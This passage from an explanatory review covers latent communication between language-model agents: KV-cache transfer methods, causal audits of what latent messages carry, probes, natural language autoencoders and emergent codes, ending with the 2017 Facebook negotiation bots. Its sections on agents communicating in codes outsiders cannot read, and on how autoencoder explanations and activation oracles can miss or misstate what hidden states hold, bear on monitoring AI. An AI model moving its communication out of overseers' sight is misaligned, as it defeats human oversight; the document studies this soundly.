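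The savings in tokens and time are larger and more consistent. LatentMAS used 70.8% fewer output tokens than the text team and ran about four times as fast. Latent steps also require computation, but each agent takes at most 80 of them, so they offset little of the saving on long problems. In a second arrangement, specialists in math, science and code worked separately and a fourth agent combined their results. LatentMAS then gained 4.6% in accuracy over the text team, used 83.7% fewer tokens and ran 4.3 times as fast. The single model was still the fastest in every row of the table.

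The speed also depends on where the agents run, because caches are large. The 32-layer model described earlier stores about 131,000 bytes per position, so a planner with a 250-token prompt and 50 latent steps would send about 39 megabytes. A thousand-token message takes up four or five kilobytes. Liu gives the condition under which sending internal states saves time:

$$t_{\text{saved}} > t_{\text{setup}} + \frac{S}{B} + t_{\text{align}} + t_{\text{inject}}$$

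where $t_{\text{saved}}$ is the time that the agents no longer spend writing and reading text, $S$ is the size of the message and $B$ is the bandwidth. The other terms are the times for setting up the transfer, adapting the message to the receiver and inserting it. At 125 megabytes per second, 39 megabytes take about 0.3 seconds to send, which could still be worthwhile if the text would have taken several seconds to write. But each agent adds to the cache it received, so every transfer is larger than the last. Later research tries to reduce this cost. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) compresses the cache between agents, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) concentrates on key layers.

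### Why different models need a translator

LatentMAS can copy key-value caches between agents unchanged because all its agents run the same model. Different models may have different numbers of layers or store keys of different lengths. Even when the sizes match, the models may have learned to represent the same thing with different numbers, just as two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order.

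Suppose the sender represents "the bank replied slowly" by the key (1, 0), and the receiver looks for it with the query (0, 1). Their product is zero, so the receiver treats the entry as irrelevant. A translator that swapped the key's two numbers would turn it into (0, 1) and raise the product to one. Real models differ in more complicated ways, so researchers train a network to do the conversion.

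Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, began by checking whether one model's cache could be converted into another's. They trained a small network to map caches from Qwen3-4B to those of Qwen3-0.6B. The converted caches fell within the range of the smaller model's own caches but covered only part of it.

They also tested whether enriching a cache improves accuracy without making the cache longer. They had a model read worked examples and then a question, and deleted the examples' part of the cache before the model answered. Its accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 58.4% without examples and 63.4% with the examples still in the cache. The keys and values for the question had evidently picked up useful information from the examples.

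### Cache-to-Cache

In the method that Fu and colleagues developed from these findings, also called Cache-to-Cache, the sender and receiver both read the same text. The software matches their tokens and pairs their layers, starting from the last. A trained network called the fuser then combines the two caches and adds the result to the receiver's own:

$$C'_n = C_n + F_n\!\left(C_n,\, C^{S}_{G(n)}\right)$$

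Here $C_n$ is the receiver's cache at layer $n$, $C^{S}_{G(n)}$ is the sender's cache at the matching layer, and $F_n$ is the fuser for that layer. A trained gate switches the addition on or off at each layer. Training adjusts the fuser and leaves both language models unchanged. When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with the converted one, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 20.7%, compared with 48.0% for the full method.

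The main tests used Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and three different senders. Accuracy averaged 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the sender wrote an analysis for the receiver to read. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, the two models took 0.40 seconds per question on the knowledge test MMLU-Redux, compared with 1.52 seconds when they communicated through text.

How much of this gain came from the other model's knowledge? Fu and colleagues also trained a fuser between two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, which have no different knowledge to offer each other. The averages over the four tests separate the effects:

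| Arrangement | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B alone | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B alone, after fine-tuning on the same data | 41.5 |
| Text from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6 |
| Fuser between two copies of Qwen3-0.6B | 46.4 |
| Fuser from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0 |

About 9.5 of the 11 points gained appeared even when the sender was a copy of the receiver, so using a different model as the sender added only about 1.5 points. The fuser between copies also outperformed text from the different model. Much of the advantage over text therefore seems to come from training the fuser, since the text method had no equivalent training. Fu and colleagues reasonably take the extra gain from the different sender as evidence of complementary understanding, but the effect is much smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

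The fuser for this pair is also large, with about 478 million parameters, nearly as many as either language model. Each fuser works in only one direction for one pair, so ten different models that all communicate with each other would need 90 fusers. Translating through a common format would need only 20 converters, one into the format and one out of it for each model. Fu and colleagues regard keeping the amount of training proportional to the number of models as an open problem.

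### Latent Cache Flow

Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) made the translator much smaller in *Latent Cache Flow*. Cache-to-Cache processes keys and values separately and at full width, although a model computes both from the same hidden state. Latent Cache Flow (LCF) compresses them together into a short list of numbers, then expands that list into changes to the receiver's cache.

| Translator from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | Size | Weighted accuracy on four tests (%) |
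|---|---|---|
| None (receiver alone) | – | 23.6 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 956 MB | 29.1 |
| LCF, 256 numbers | 107 MB | 32.9 |
| LCF, 128 numbers | 39 MB | 31.9 |
| LCF, 128 numbers, nine layers only | 13 MB | 31.3 |

A list of 512 numbers did worse than one of 256, and a list of 64 did worse than Cache-to-Cache. Rossi and colleagues suggest that some compression helps because it constrains training. The success of the nine-layer version suggests that most of the useful changes occur in a few middle and later layers of the receiver.

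Both methods assume that the two models have read the same text, but agents usually communicate because they have read different things. An extension, LCF-X, therefore condenses the sender's whole cache into a fixed-size summary that doesn't refer to particular positions. Rossi and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They gave the sender and the receiver five paragraphs each, including one of the two required paragraphs.

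With only its own half, the receiver gave the exact answer to 14.5% of questions. A text message of up to 200 tokens from the sender raised this to 20.5%, and LCF-X raised it to 25.3%. The receiver began its answer after 48 milliseconds with LCF-X and 410 milliseconds with text.

However, the receiver scored only 16.8% when it read all ten paragraphs itself. It scored higher with LCF-X than with full access to the evidence, which suggests that LCF-X did more than transfer missing facts. Rossi and colleagues had trained LCF-X on other HotpotQA questions, so it may also have helped the receiver give short answers in the expected form. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. Both agents were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, so the test does not show communication between different models.

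Newer work relaxes some of these limits. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) trains a translator for models that may differ in depth, cache dimensions and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes CacheFuse, which mixes two caches in fixed proportions and needs no trained translator. The caches must have the same dimensions, and the experiments used only Qwen3 models with a common tokenizer.

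### ThoughtComm and shared workspaces

ThoughtComm, a 2025 method, tries to identify the underlying "thoughts" that produce the agents' hidden states, whereas the methods above pass a message along a chain or between a pair. Du and colleagues write that it extracts these thoughts with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. The system then inserts them at the start of an agent's input, guided by the dependencies it has found. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that ThoughtComm comes with formal proofs that agents can reach mutual understanding through internal states alone.

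Another system, BIGMAS, gives all agents a common workspace. According to Liu, agents write structured latent messages there and read each other's, while a central program manages the exchange. With many agents, this could avoid the need for a separate connection between every pair.

### From research to products

Latent communication remains mostly a research method for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It requires reading the sender's internal states and inserting them into the receiver, and the public interfaces of closed models generally don't allow either. Most of the experiments described here used models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on question-answering, math and coding tests, often with only two agents. Fu and colleagues list complex agent tasks with tools and many rounds of reasoning as future work.

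Liu's survey covers work up to July 15, 2026 and compares 18 representative works. It mentions no deployed product in which agents exchange latent messages. Rossi and colleagues have applied for a patent on Latent Cache Flow, which may suggest commercial interest but doesn't show commercial use. A company with a closed model has full access to its internal states and could use such methods without announcing it, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that nobody uses them.

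Liu distinguishes sending latent messages from reusing a KV cache just to save computation, which doesn't necessarily give any agent new information. When people need to check what agents tell each other, Liu recommends combining a short readable statement with a latent message that carries the detail.

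## Testing what an internal-state message conveys

A higher score after latent communication does not show that one agent passed information to another. In Cache-to-Cache, most of the improvement appeared even when the sender was a copy of the receiver. Using a group of agents also adds instructions, context and computation, any of which could raise the score without a useful message.

*LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these influences in LatentMAS, where agents pass KV caches along a chain. It compared the full system with a version that kept the earlier agents' prompts in the cache but left out their latent thoughts. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests.

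| Arrangement | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Earlier agents' prompts only | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Prompts and latent thoughts (LatentMAS) | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Prompts and latent thoughts replaced by zeros | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| Team that exchanges text | 80.6 | 83.0 |

The prompts alone improved on the single model, but adding latent thoughts made the results worse. In the 8B model, the matrix $W_a$, which converts hidden states into inputs, caused most of the damage. That model learns its input and output vectors separately, and $W_a$ maps one set to the other very poorly. Without the matrix, accuracy returned to 81.5%. The 4B model uses the same vectors for both purposes, so $W_a$ changes almost nothing, but accuracy still fell from 79.5% with one latent step per agent to 64.3% with 80 steps.

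Zou and colleagues had reported much better results for LatentMAS. On the programming test MBPP+ with Qwen3-8B, they measured 74.6%, while Yang and colleagues measured 26.5%. The gap is so large that differences in settings or software probably explain part of it. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that removing the transfer between agents did no harm on math and science. It also reports that the latent system beat a single agent on programming, but a team exchanging text did much better still.

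None of these comparisons shows what the receiver takes from a message. To find out, researchers have to change the message and keep everything else the same.

### Four conditions for each question

Zhang and Emu ran such an experiment, which they call a causal audit, on LatentMAS in July 2026 (*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*). The software removes or replaces the sender's message just before it enters the receiver, while the receiver's model, prompt and settings stay the same. The receiver answers each question with the real message and under three other conditions.

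| What the receiver gets instead of the real message | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| No message | Whether the message changes accuracy at all |
| The sender's message about another question | Whether content about this question matters |
| A message that the receiver generates itself, with matched computation | Whether a separate agent adds anything |

The message about another question is the most informative control because it has the same format and sender as the real one and is about as long. Suppose the web shop's refund agent is working on order 4471 and receives a message about order 3902. If the agent does as well as it does with the right message, the benefit can't have come from facts about order 4471.

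If $U$ is the receiver's accuracy under each condition, the total effect of the message splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{other}})$$

The first part is the effect that remains when the message is about another question. The second is the effect of the message's specific content, which Zhang and Emu call the content-attributable gain. For each question, they averaged the results of four different wrong messages. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

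| Test and model | Questions | Total effect | Kept with another question's message | Specific content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

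MATH-500 contains competition problems, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions. Zhang and Emu ran GSM8K three times with the 4B model and twice with the 8B model. They ran ARC-Challenge twice with each model and MATH-500 only once.

On GSM8K with the 4B model, a message about another question lowered the receiver's score by 6.17 points, and the right content raised it by 5.17, leaving a total effect of −1.00. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero. With the 8B model, both signs reverse, so the GSM8K results don't support a general rule about whether messages help through their content.

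On MATH-500, the 4B model's gain of 15 points is nine more correct answers out of 60. When the message was about a different problem, five of the nine remained on average. The message's specific content accounts for the other four, but the interval for its effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the gain. For the 8B model on MATH-500 and both models on ARC-Challenge, the interval for specific content includes zero.

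It is not clear why a message about the wrong problem would help. One possible reason is that the cache also contains the earlier agents' instructions, which are the same for every question.

On GSM8K, the 4B model scored 2.00 points higher with a self-generated message than with the sender's, although the interval includes zero. The message's specific content was useful there, but it did not clearly have to come from a second agent. On MATH-500, the 8B model scored 10.00 points higher with the sender's message than with its own (interval 2.50 to 20.00). Zhang and Emu take this as a sign that a separate agent can add value even when specific content adds little. But the model kept 8.13 of those 10 points when it received the sender's messages about other problems, so most of what the second agent added was not information about the problem at hand.

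Zhang and Emu also measured how much a message changes the receiver's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Large changes did not reliably come with better accuracy, so a message can affect the receiver strongly without helping it. The samples were too small to show that any effect was negligible, which the study defined as within one point of zero.

### When the sender has private information

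If replacing a message makes no difference, the channel may have failed to carry the content, or the receiver may not have needed it. The August 2026 audit *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath) distinguished these cases by controlling what the receiver knew.

In one set of tests, only the sender saw a list of four made-up pairs of names and signal words, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver saw one signal word and had to choose which of four names went with it. The software generated new pairs for each question, so the receiver could not know the answer from training and, without the sender's help, could only guess.

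With the real LatentMAS cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read a list that could not answer the question, the receiver scored 23.4% to 25.2%, about what guessing would give. With the cache from another question, the receiver scored 10.6% to 12.0% because it usually followed the wrong list, giving the answer that was correct for the other question in about 64% of cases.

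This is strong evidence that the cache carried specific facts and that the receiver used them. Four other models showed the same pattern, although Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only about 85% with the right cache. The result also held for Qwen3-8B when the pairs appeared in short paragraphs instead of a list. The receiver scored just as well when it read the facts as ordinary text, so the test doesn't show that the cache works better than writing.

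Cheng and colleagues then used standard tests, where the receiver sees the whole question and can often solve it alone. For each test and model, they ran 500 questions five times with the right cache and with one from another question. Accuracy on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B was 93.68% in both conditions. Across three sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and Qwen3-8B on MedQA, an equivalence test bounded the effect of the right cache to within 2.8 points in either direction. The only advantage they detected was 1.52 points, on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B. Mistral-Nemo showed no detectable advantage, but its results were too uncertain to establish the same limit.

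The limit comes from LatentMAS's reported 2.8% gain over a text team. That gain was relative, and only about 1.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, so the limit is looser than it appears. The 90% intervals for Qwen3-8B rule out even a 1.3-point benefit on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, but not on MedQA, where the interval extends to 2.14 points.

The MedQA results also show how a test without a mismatched message can mislead. Setting the whole cache to zero reduced accuracy by 14.7 points, but using a cache from another question reduced it by only 0.4 points. The receiver needed a normally formed cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache was about. Someone who saw only the first result could wrongly conclude that the receiver depended on what the sender had worked out.

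The August result for GSM8K with Qwen3-4B is in the same direction as Zhang and Emu's 5.17 points but much smaller. It is based on 2,500 answers per condition, compared with 300 for the real message in the July audit, so it is probably the better guide to the size of the effect. The two audits also used different questions, so their results need not match exactly.

A channel may fail to carry information even when the receiver needs it. Cheng and colleagues ran the private-pairs test on a released Cache-to-Cache translator and on KVComm, which passes on only selected layers of the cache.

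| System | Correct with the right cache (%) | Correct with another question's cache (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 11.1 |
| KVComm, Qwen3-8B | 31.6 | 22.6 |
| Cache-to-Cache, Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 23.0 | 22.7 |

KVComm carried some of the private information, and Cache-to-Cache carried none that the test could detect. But Cache-to-Cache is meant for two models that have read the same text, so this test used it outside its original purpose.

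### Messages between diffusion models

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, October 2026) extended these controls to another type of language model, the diffusion model, which starts with a passage full of blanks and fills in and revises many positions at once over several passes. The team trained small add-on networks that compress one agent's state into four lists of 128 numbers and insert them into another agent's next pass.

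One experiment tested two Dream-7B agents on QASC, a set of science questions with eight answer choices each. Each question depends on two facts, and each agent saw only one of them, mixed in with irrelevant statements. On 1,000 questions, the receiver scored 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages from another question. It scored 34.0 points higher with the right messages than with the wrong ones (95% interval 30.7 to 37.2).

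This difference overstates how useful the messages were, because it includes the harm that misleading messages did. The right messages added 8.2 points compared with no message. It is also unclear what the messages conveyed. During training, Gazzaev and colleagues rewarded the add-on network for preserving the correct answer label, so a message may have carried the sender's best guess instead of the scientific fact. That would explain why wrong messages did so much harm, since they would have carried guesses from questions with different answers.

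A more controlled task gave one agent the number of a slot and the other a table of ten codes. The first agent had to send the slot number, and the second had to send back the matching code. With the right messages, the first agent answered correctly every time, compared with 9.8% of the time without messages. When the experimenters changed the code in the second agent's table, the first agent gave the new code every time. The researchers could therefore predict how changing a fact given to one agent would change the other's answer, without reading the numbers in the messages.

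The best time to communicate depended on the task. On QASC, a single message just before the final answer raised accuracy to 87.8%, seven points higher than with four rounds of messages. On the code task, one late message gave only 10.8% accuracy, because the second agent learned too late which code to look up. Gazzaev and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each task, and early attempts to reuse one on a different task showed no detectable benefit. They have not yet compared these messages with equivalent text.

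### Reading hidden states with linear probes

Replacing a whole message can show that its content matters, but unless the experimenters know which fact they changed, it doesn't show what that content is. A linear probe looks for one chosen piece of information in the numbers themselves. To detect whether the web shop's agent has registered a slow bank, a researcher collects hidden states $h$ from cases with and without a slow bank and fits a simple classifier:

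$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the bank was slow, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If $h = (2, -1)$, $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = 0$, the sum is 1 and the probe gives a probability of 0.73. The researcher then tests the probe on cases left out of its training data.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier might learn to solve the task itself instead of reading what the hidden state already encodes. The study also kept all hidden states from the same question in the same data split, because otherwise a probe could score well by recognizing a chain of reasoning it had already seen.

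*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, looked for three kinds of information in the hidden states of a four-agent system that worked on math, science and programming. Linear methods identified the type of task almost perfectly, as well as which agent had produced a state. Each agent in such a system has different instructions, so it is not very surprising that its hidden states reveal its role.

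Hidden states contained information about whether the answer would be right, most strongly in the middle layers. But this signal was just as strong when a single agent worked alone, which suggests it comes from the underlying model rather than from collaboration. The agents' states also largely repeated each other's information and left most of the available dimensions effectively unused.

Yang and colleagues tested how much detail survives a series of latent thoughts. They trained probes to identify the broad field (physics, chemistry or biology) and narrower subfield of questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. They compared the probes' results on the planner's latent thoughts with those on its hidden states while it wrote text. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B and use macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight.

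| States given to the probe | Field | Subfield |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros (baseline) | 21.7 | 6.1 |
| First state, text | 89.0 | 43.7 |
| First state, latent | 89.0 | 47.1 |
| First 20 states, text | 94.7 | 62.1 |
| First 20 states, latent | 61.8 | 22.6 |

The first latent thought held as much information as the first text state, but the probes recovered far less from 20 latent thoughts than from the first alone. The number of states cannot fully explain this drop, because the text probe also had 20 and its results improved. The subfield also became harder to recover than the broad field, so latent thoughts may preserve a problem's topic better than its details. The probes do not show whether the next agent would have used those details.

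### Information that is present but not used

A message may contain information that has no effect on the receiver. Suppose the message consists of two numbers, $c$ for whether the bank was slow and $r$ for the sender's role, and the receiver's decision depends on $3c + 0r$. A probe can read $r$ perfectly, but changing $r$ never changes the decision.

A linear probe can also miss information that the receiver uses. If $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ mean "issue the refund" while $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ mean "refuse it", no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the two meanings. A language model has many layers and could learn to check whether the signs match, so a linear probe's failure to find information in a message is weak evidence that the message contains none.

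Attention patterns are similarly limited as evidence. *HyLaT* (2026), which describes agents that exchange both text and latent messages, found that in the second round of discussion, agents producing latent tokens attended mainly to the other agent's latent tokens. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence of an exchange. But an agent could attend to a message and still give the answer it would have given without the message.

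One way to connect the two questions is to train a probe to predict the effect of a state. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* took hidden states from a model that was reasoning step by step and inserted them into a run where it had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the states from LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% from Qwen 2.5 7B led to the right answer. The paper then trained probes to predict which states would do so, so the label was the result of an intervention, not just a property of the original question.

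A similar issue arises when a single model reasons in hidden states without passing them to other models. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that on logical reasoning tests, such models could almost always give the same final answers without their latent steps. Where the steps were necessary, researchers could recover the correct reasoning for up to 65% to 93% of correct predictions. So it makes sense to check whether a latent message affects the answer before trying to interpret it.

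### Translating hidden states into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, whereas natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce an open description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that are trained together. The verbalizer turns a hidden state $h$ into an English explanation, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the hidden state from that explanation alone.

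Both begin as copies of the model under study. They first learn from summaries of text, which gives the explanations a readable style, and then train to make the rebuilt state $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's NLAs started at around 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

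In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

Activation oracles, a related method, are language models that answer questions about another model's hidden states. A supervisor could ask one whether a state concerns the bank. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle may therefore fail to mention a concept that the hidden state contains.

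### How to check a translation

High reconstruction quality shows that an explanation contains enough information to rebuild much of a hidden state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this doesn't make the explanation true. A sentence can identify a state while describing it wrongly, just as an inaccurate nickname can still identify a person.

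*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this distinction. A score based on reconstruction ranked the original explanation of a state above explanations of other states in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original above fluent versions of the same explanation with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A small change of wording can reverse the meaning of a claim, but changing one token moved the reconstructed state by only 1.6 degrees on average, while the reconstruction already missed the true state by 22 degrees.

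Researchers therefore need checks beyond the overall score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used cases where they already knew some of what a state should contain. They also paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the verbalizer and reconstructor were probably not relying on a private code hidden in the wording.

Individual claims need separate checks. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests whether each claim is true of the hidden state and whether removing it affects the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test, removing true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge single claims reliably. Their explanations often contained invented details, such as the name of a historical source that did not appear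 in the text. General themes were more reliable, especially when they recurred in the explanations of neighboring tokens.

More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard training adds more and more unsupported details, even as the explanations become more useful for predicting behavior. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of hidden states that would fit an explanation and reportedly limits this growth. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether explanations reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. Every score improved early in training, but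 some later fell, so a developer can't simply train for as long as possible.

Even a true explanation may describe something the model does not use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing explanations. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme about a rabbit, they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse and edited related words to match. They then rebuilt a hidden state from each version and added the difference to the model's real state. When the added difference was strong enough, the model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. The other attempts may have failed because the reconstruction was poor or the plan was spread over several tokens, so they don't necessarily mean that the explanation was wrong.

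These experiments examined hidden states within one model. The original NLA reads one position at one layer, but a relayed KV cache covers many positions and layers. Bazzani and Mossing have extended the method to read several positions and layers, which could make it more suitable for messages between agents. A researcher could then change "the bank replied slowly" to "the bank replied quickly" in the translation, rebuild the message from the edited text and check whether the receiving agent looks for a different cause of the double charge.

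## Codes that agents learn among themselves

A message in a learned code can be as hard to read as a hidden state, even if it is made of ordinary words or digits, because outsiders may have no way to look up its meaning. Philosophers and computer scientists studied such codes in simple games long before language models existed. Those games show how a code forms and what an observer needs to read it.

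### How reward gives a signal its meaning

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic game in 1969. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal, which has no meaning at the start. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players earn 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, explains how players can learn a code, using a picture of urns. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls that stand for signals. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls that stand for acts. Each player draws a ball at random from the urn that applies and does what it indicates. If they succeed, each puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. The chance that the sender uses signal $m$ in state $s$ is then

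$$\sigma(m \mid s) = \frac{R(m \mid s)}{\sum_{m'} R(m' \mid s)}$$

where $R(m \mid s)$ is the number of $m$ balls in the urn for $s$.

Suppose one of the web shop's agents can see whether the bank is slow or the payment code is broken, and another has to fix the fault. The signals are 0 and 1, and every urn starts with one ball of each kind, so the pair succeeds half the time. In the first round the bank is slow, the sender happens to send 0 and the receiver happens to choose the right repair. The next time the bank is slow, their chance of success is

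$$\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 0.61$$

After one lucky guess, the receiver has begun to connect signal 0 with the bank, so that signal now works only a third of the time for the broken payment code. Signal 1 still works half the time, so the sender will tend to collect more balls for it in that state, and both signals are starting to acquire a meaning.

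With the opposite luck, the pair would have learned the reverse code, which works just as well. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, points out that any reordering of the signals in a perfect code gives another perfect code. Five states and five signals therefore allow $5! = 120$ equally good codes. If the five states are equally common, all 120 codes produce each signal equally often, so an outsider who records only the signals can't tell which code the agents learned.

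An outsider has to see the signals in use to work out the code. If the record also shows what the sender saw, the first entry cuts the number of possible codes from 120 to 24, and the next three new states cut it to 6, 2 and 1. Getting down to one code takes about 6.4 rounds on average, because some states repeat. The outsider can also record what the receiver does after each signal. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) distinguishes a signal's descriptive meaning, which relates to what the sender saw, from its indicative meaning, which relates to what the receiver does. The two can differ, and *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, describes agents that use a word one way when sending and another way when receiving.

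Players don't always reach a perfect code. With three states, the sender may use one signal for two of them and leave another signal unused. The receiver then responds to the shared signal with an act that suits one of the two states and fails in the other. Neither player can improve the result alone, because the receiver has not learned to respond differently to the unused signal. Skyrms reports that almost every starting point leads to a perfect code when there are two equally likely states, but a sizable share lead to a partial code when there are three.

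Agents can fail to form a code when sending signals or listening to them lowers their payoffs. In one of Skyrms's examples, state 1 occurs a third of the time. Sending signal 1 lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3, sending signal 2 doesn't lower it, and listening lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.1. With a working code, each player would earn 0.9 on average. If the sender always sends signal 2 and the receiver always assumes state 2, each earns only 0.67. But they keep doing this because neither gains by changing alone. The receiver would ignore signal 1 if the sender used it, and would learn nothing by listening to a sender who always sends signal 2.

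### Neural networks and reusable parts

In later experiments, neural networks took the place of the urns. An agent receives an observation $o$, sends a message $m$ and later receives a reward $r$. A common training rule changes its weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta \theta = \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid o)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $b$ is the reward the agent would normally expect, and $\pi_\theta(m \mid o)$ is the probability of sending $m$ after observing $o$. If the reward is higher than expected, the message becomes more likely in similar situations. No human language enters the calculation unless the developer adds it.

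A code learned this way can work even if the receiver never learns what its separate parts mean. In Freeborn's example, a professor wears a dress or a suit, in red or blue. One sender signals the garment and another signals the color. The standard receiver has a separate urn for each pair of signals, so it learns what "dress" and "red" mean together but never what "red" means by itself. If the garment signal is lost, the receiver can't learn anything from the color signal.

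A receiver that treats each pair of signals as a single unit learns more slowly. With ten garments and ten colors, it has to learn 100 pairs instead of 20 parts, and it has to guess when a pair is new. An outsider who noticed that one sender always signals the garment and the other the color could do better, because a few known pairs would reveal the meaning of their parts, and so of many other pairs.

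The problem is how the receiver learns. Freeborn built a receiver that learns from each part of the message separately, and it acquired reusable meanings. People do this readily in similar experiments, and some neural networks have also done it. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, then at OpenAI, reported in 2017 that agents trained to coordinate had developed a language with combinable parts (according to Kahn 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*).

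### The negotiation agents of 2017

Agents that start with English can also lose it. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook to divide books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, totalling 10 points. If the two agents reported different deals at the end, both scored zero.

The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. After this training, the agents wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers trained them further by having them negotiate with each other and rewarding the points they won. When both agents kept learning, their language became less like human language. Snopes, a fact-checking website, quotes a line in which one agent says that balls "have zero to me" and then repeats "to me" many times.

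Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that there was "no reward to sticking to English language". An agent might say a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. This repetition is easy to learn by trial and error, and it is not penalized if the reward depends only on the deal.

The Facebook team stopped the runs in which English had drifted because, as The Independent quotes Mike Lewis, the first author, "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the agents down because their private language frightened the researchers, but Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project had continued. Batra objected at the time that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as unplugging an AI, as Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) reports.

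The published paper describes two remedies. First, only one agent learned from rewards. Its partner was a fixed model of human negotiators, trained only on human English, so a private shorthand was of little use. Second, the researchers added one round of training on the human dialogues after every four updates from rewards.

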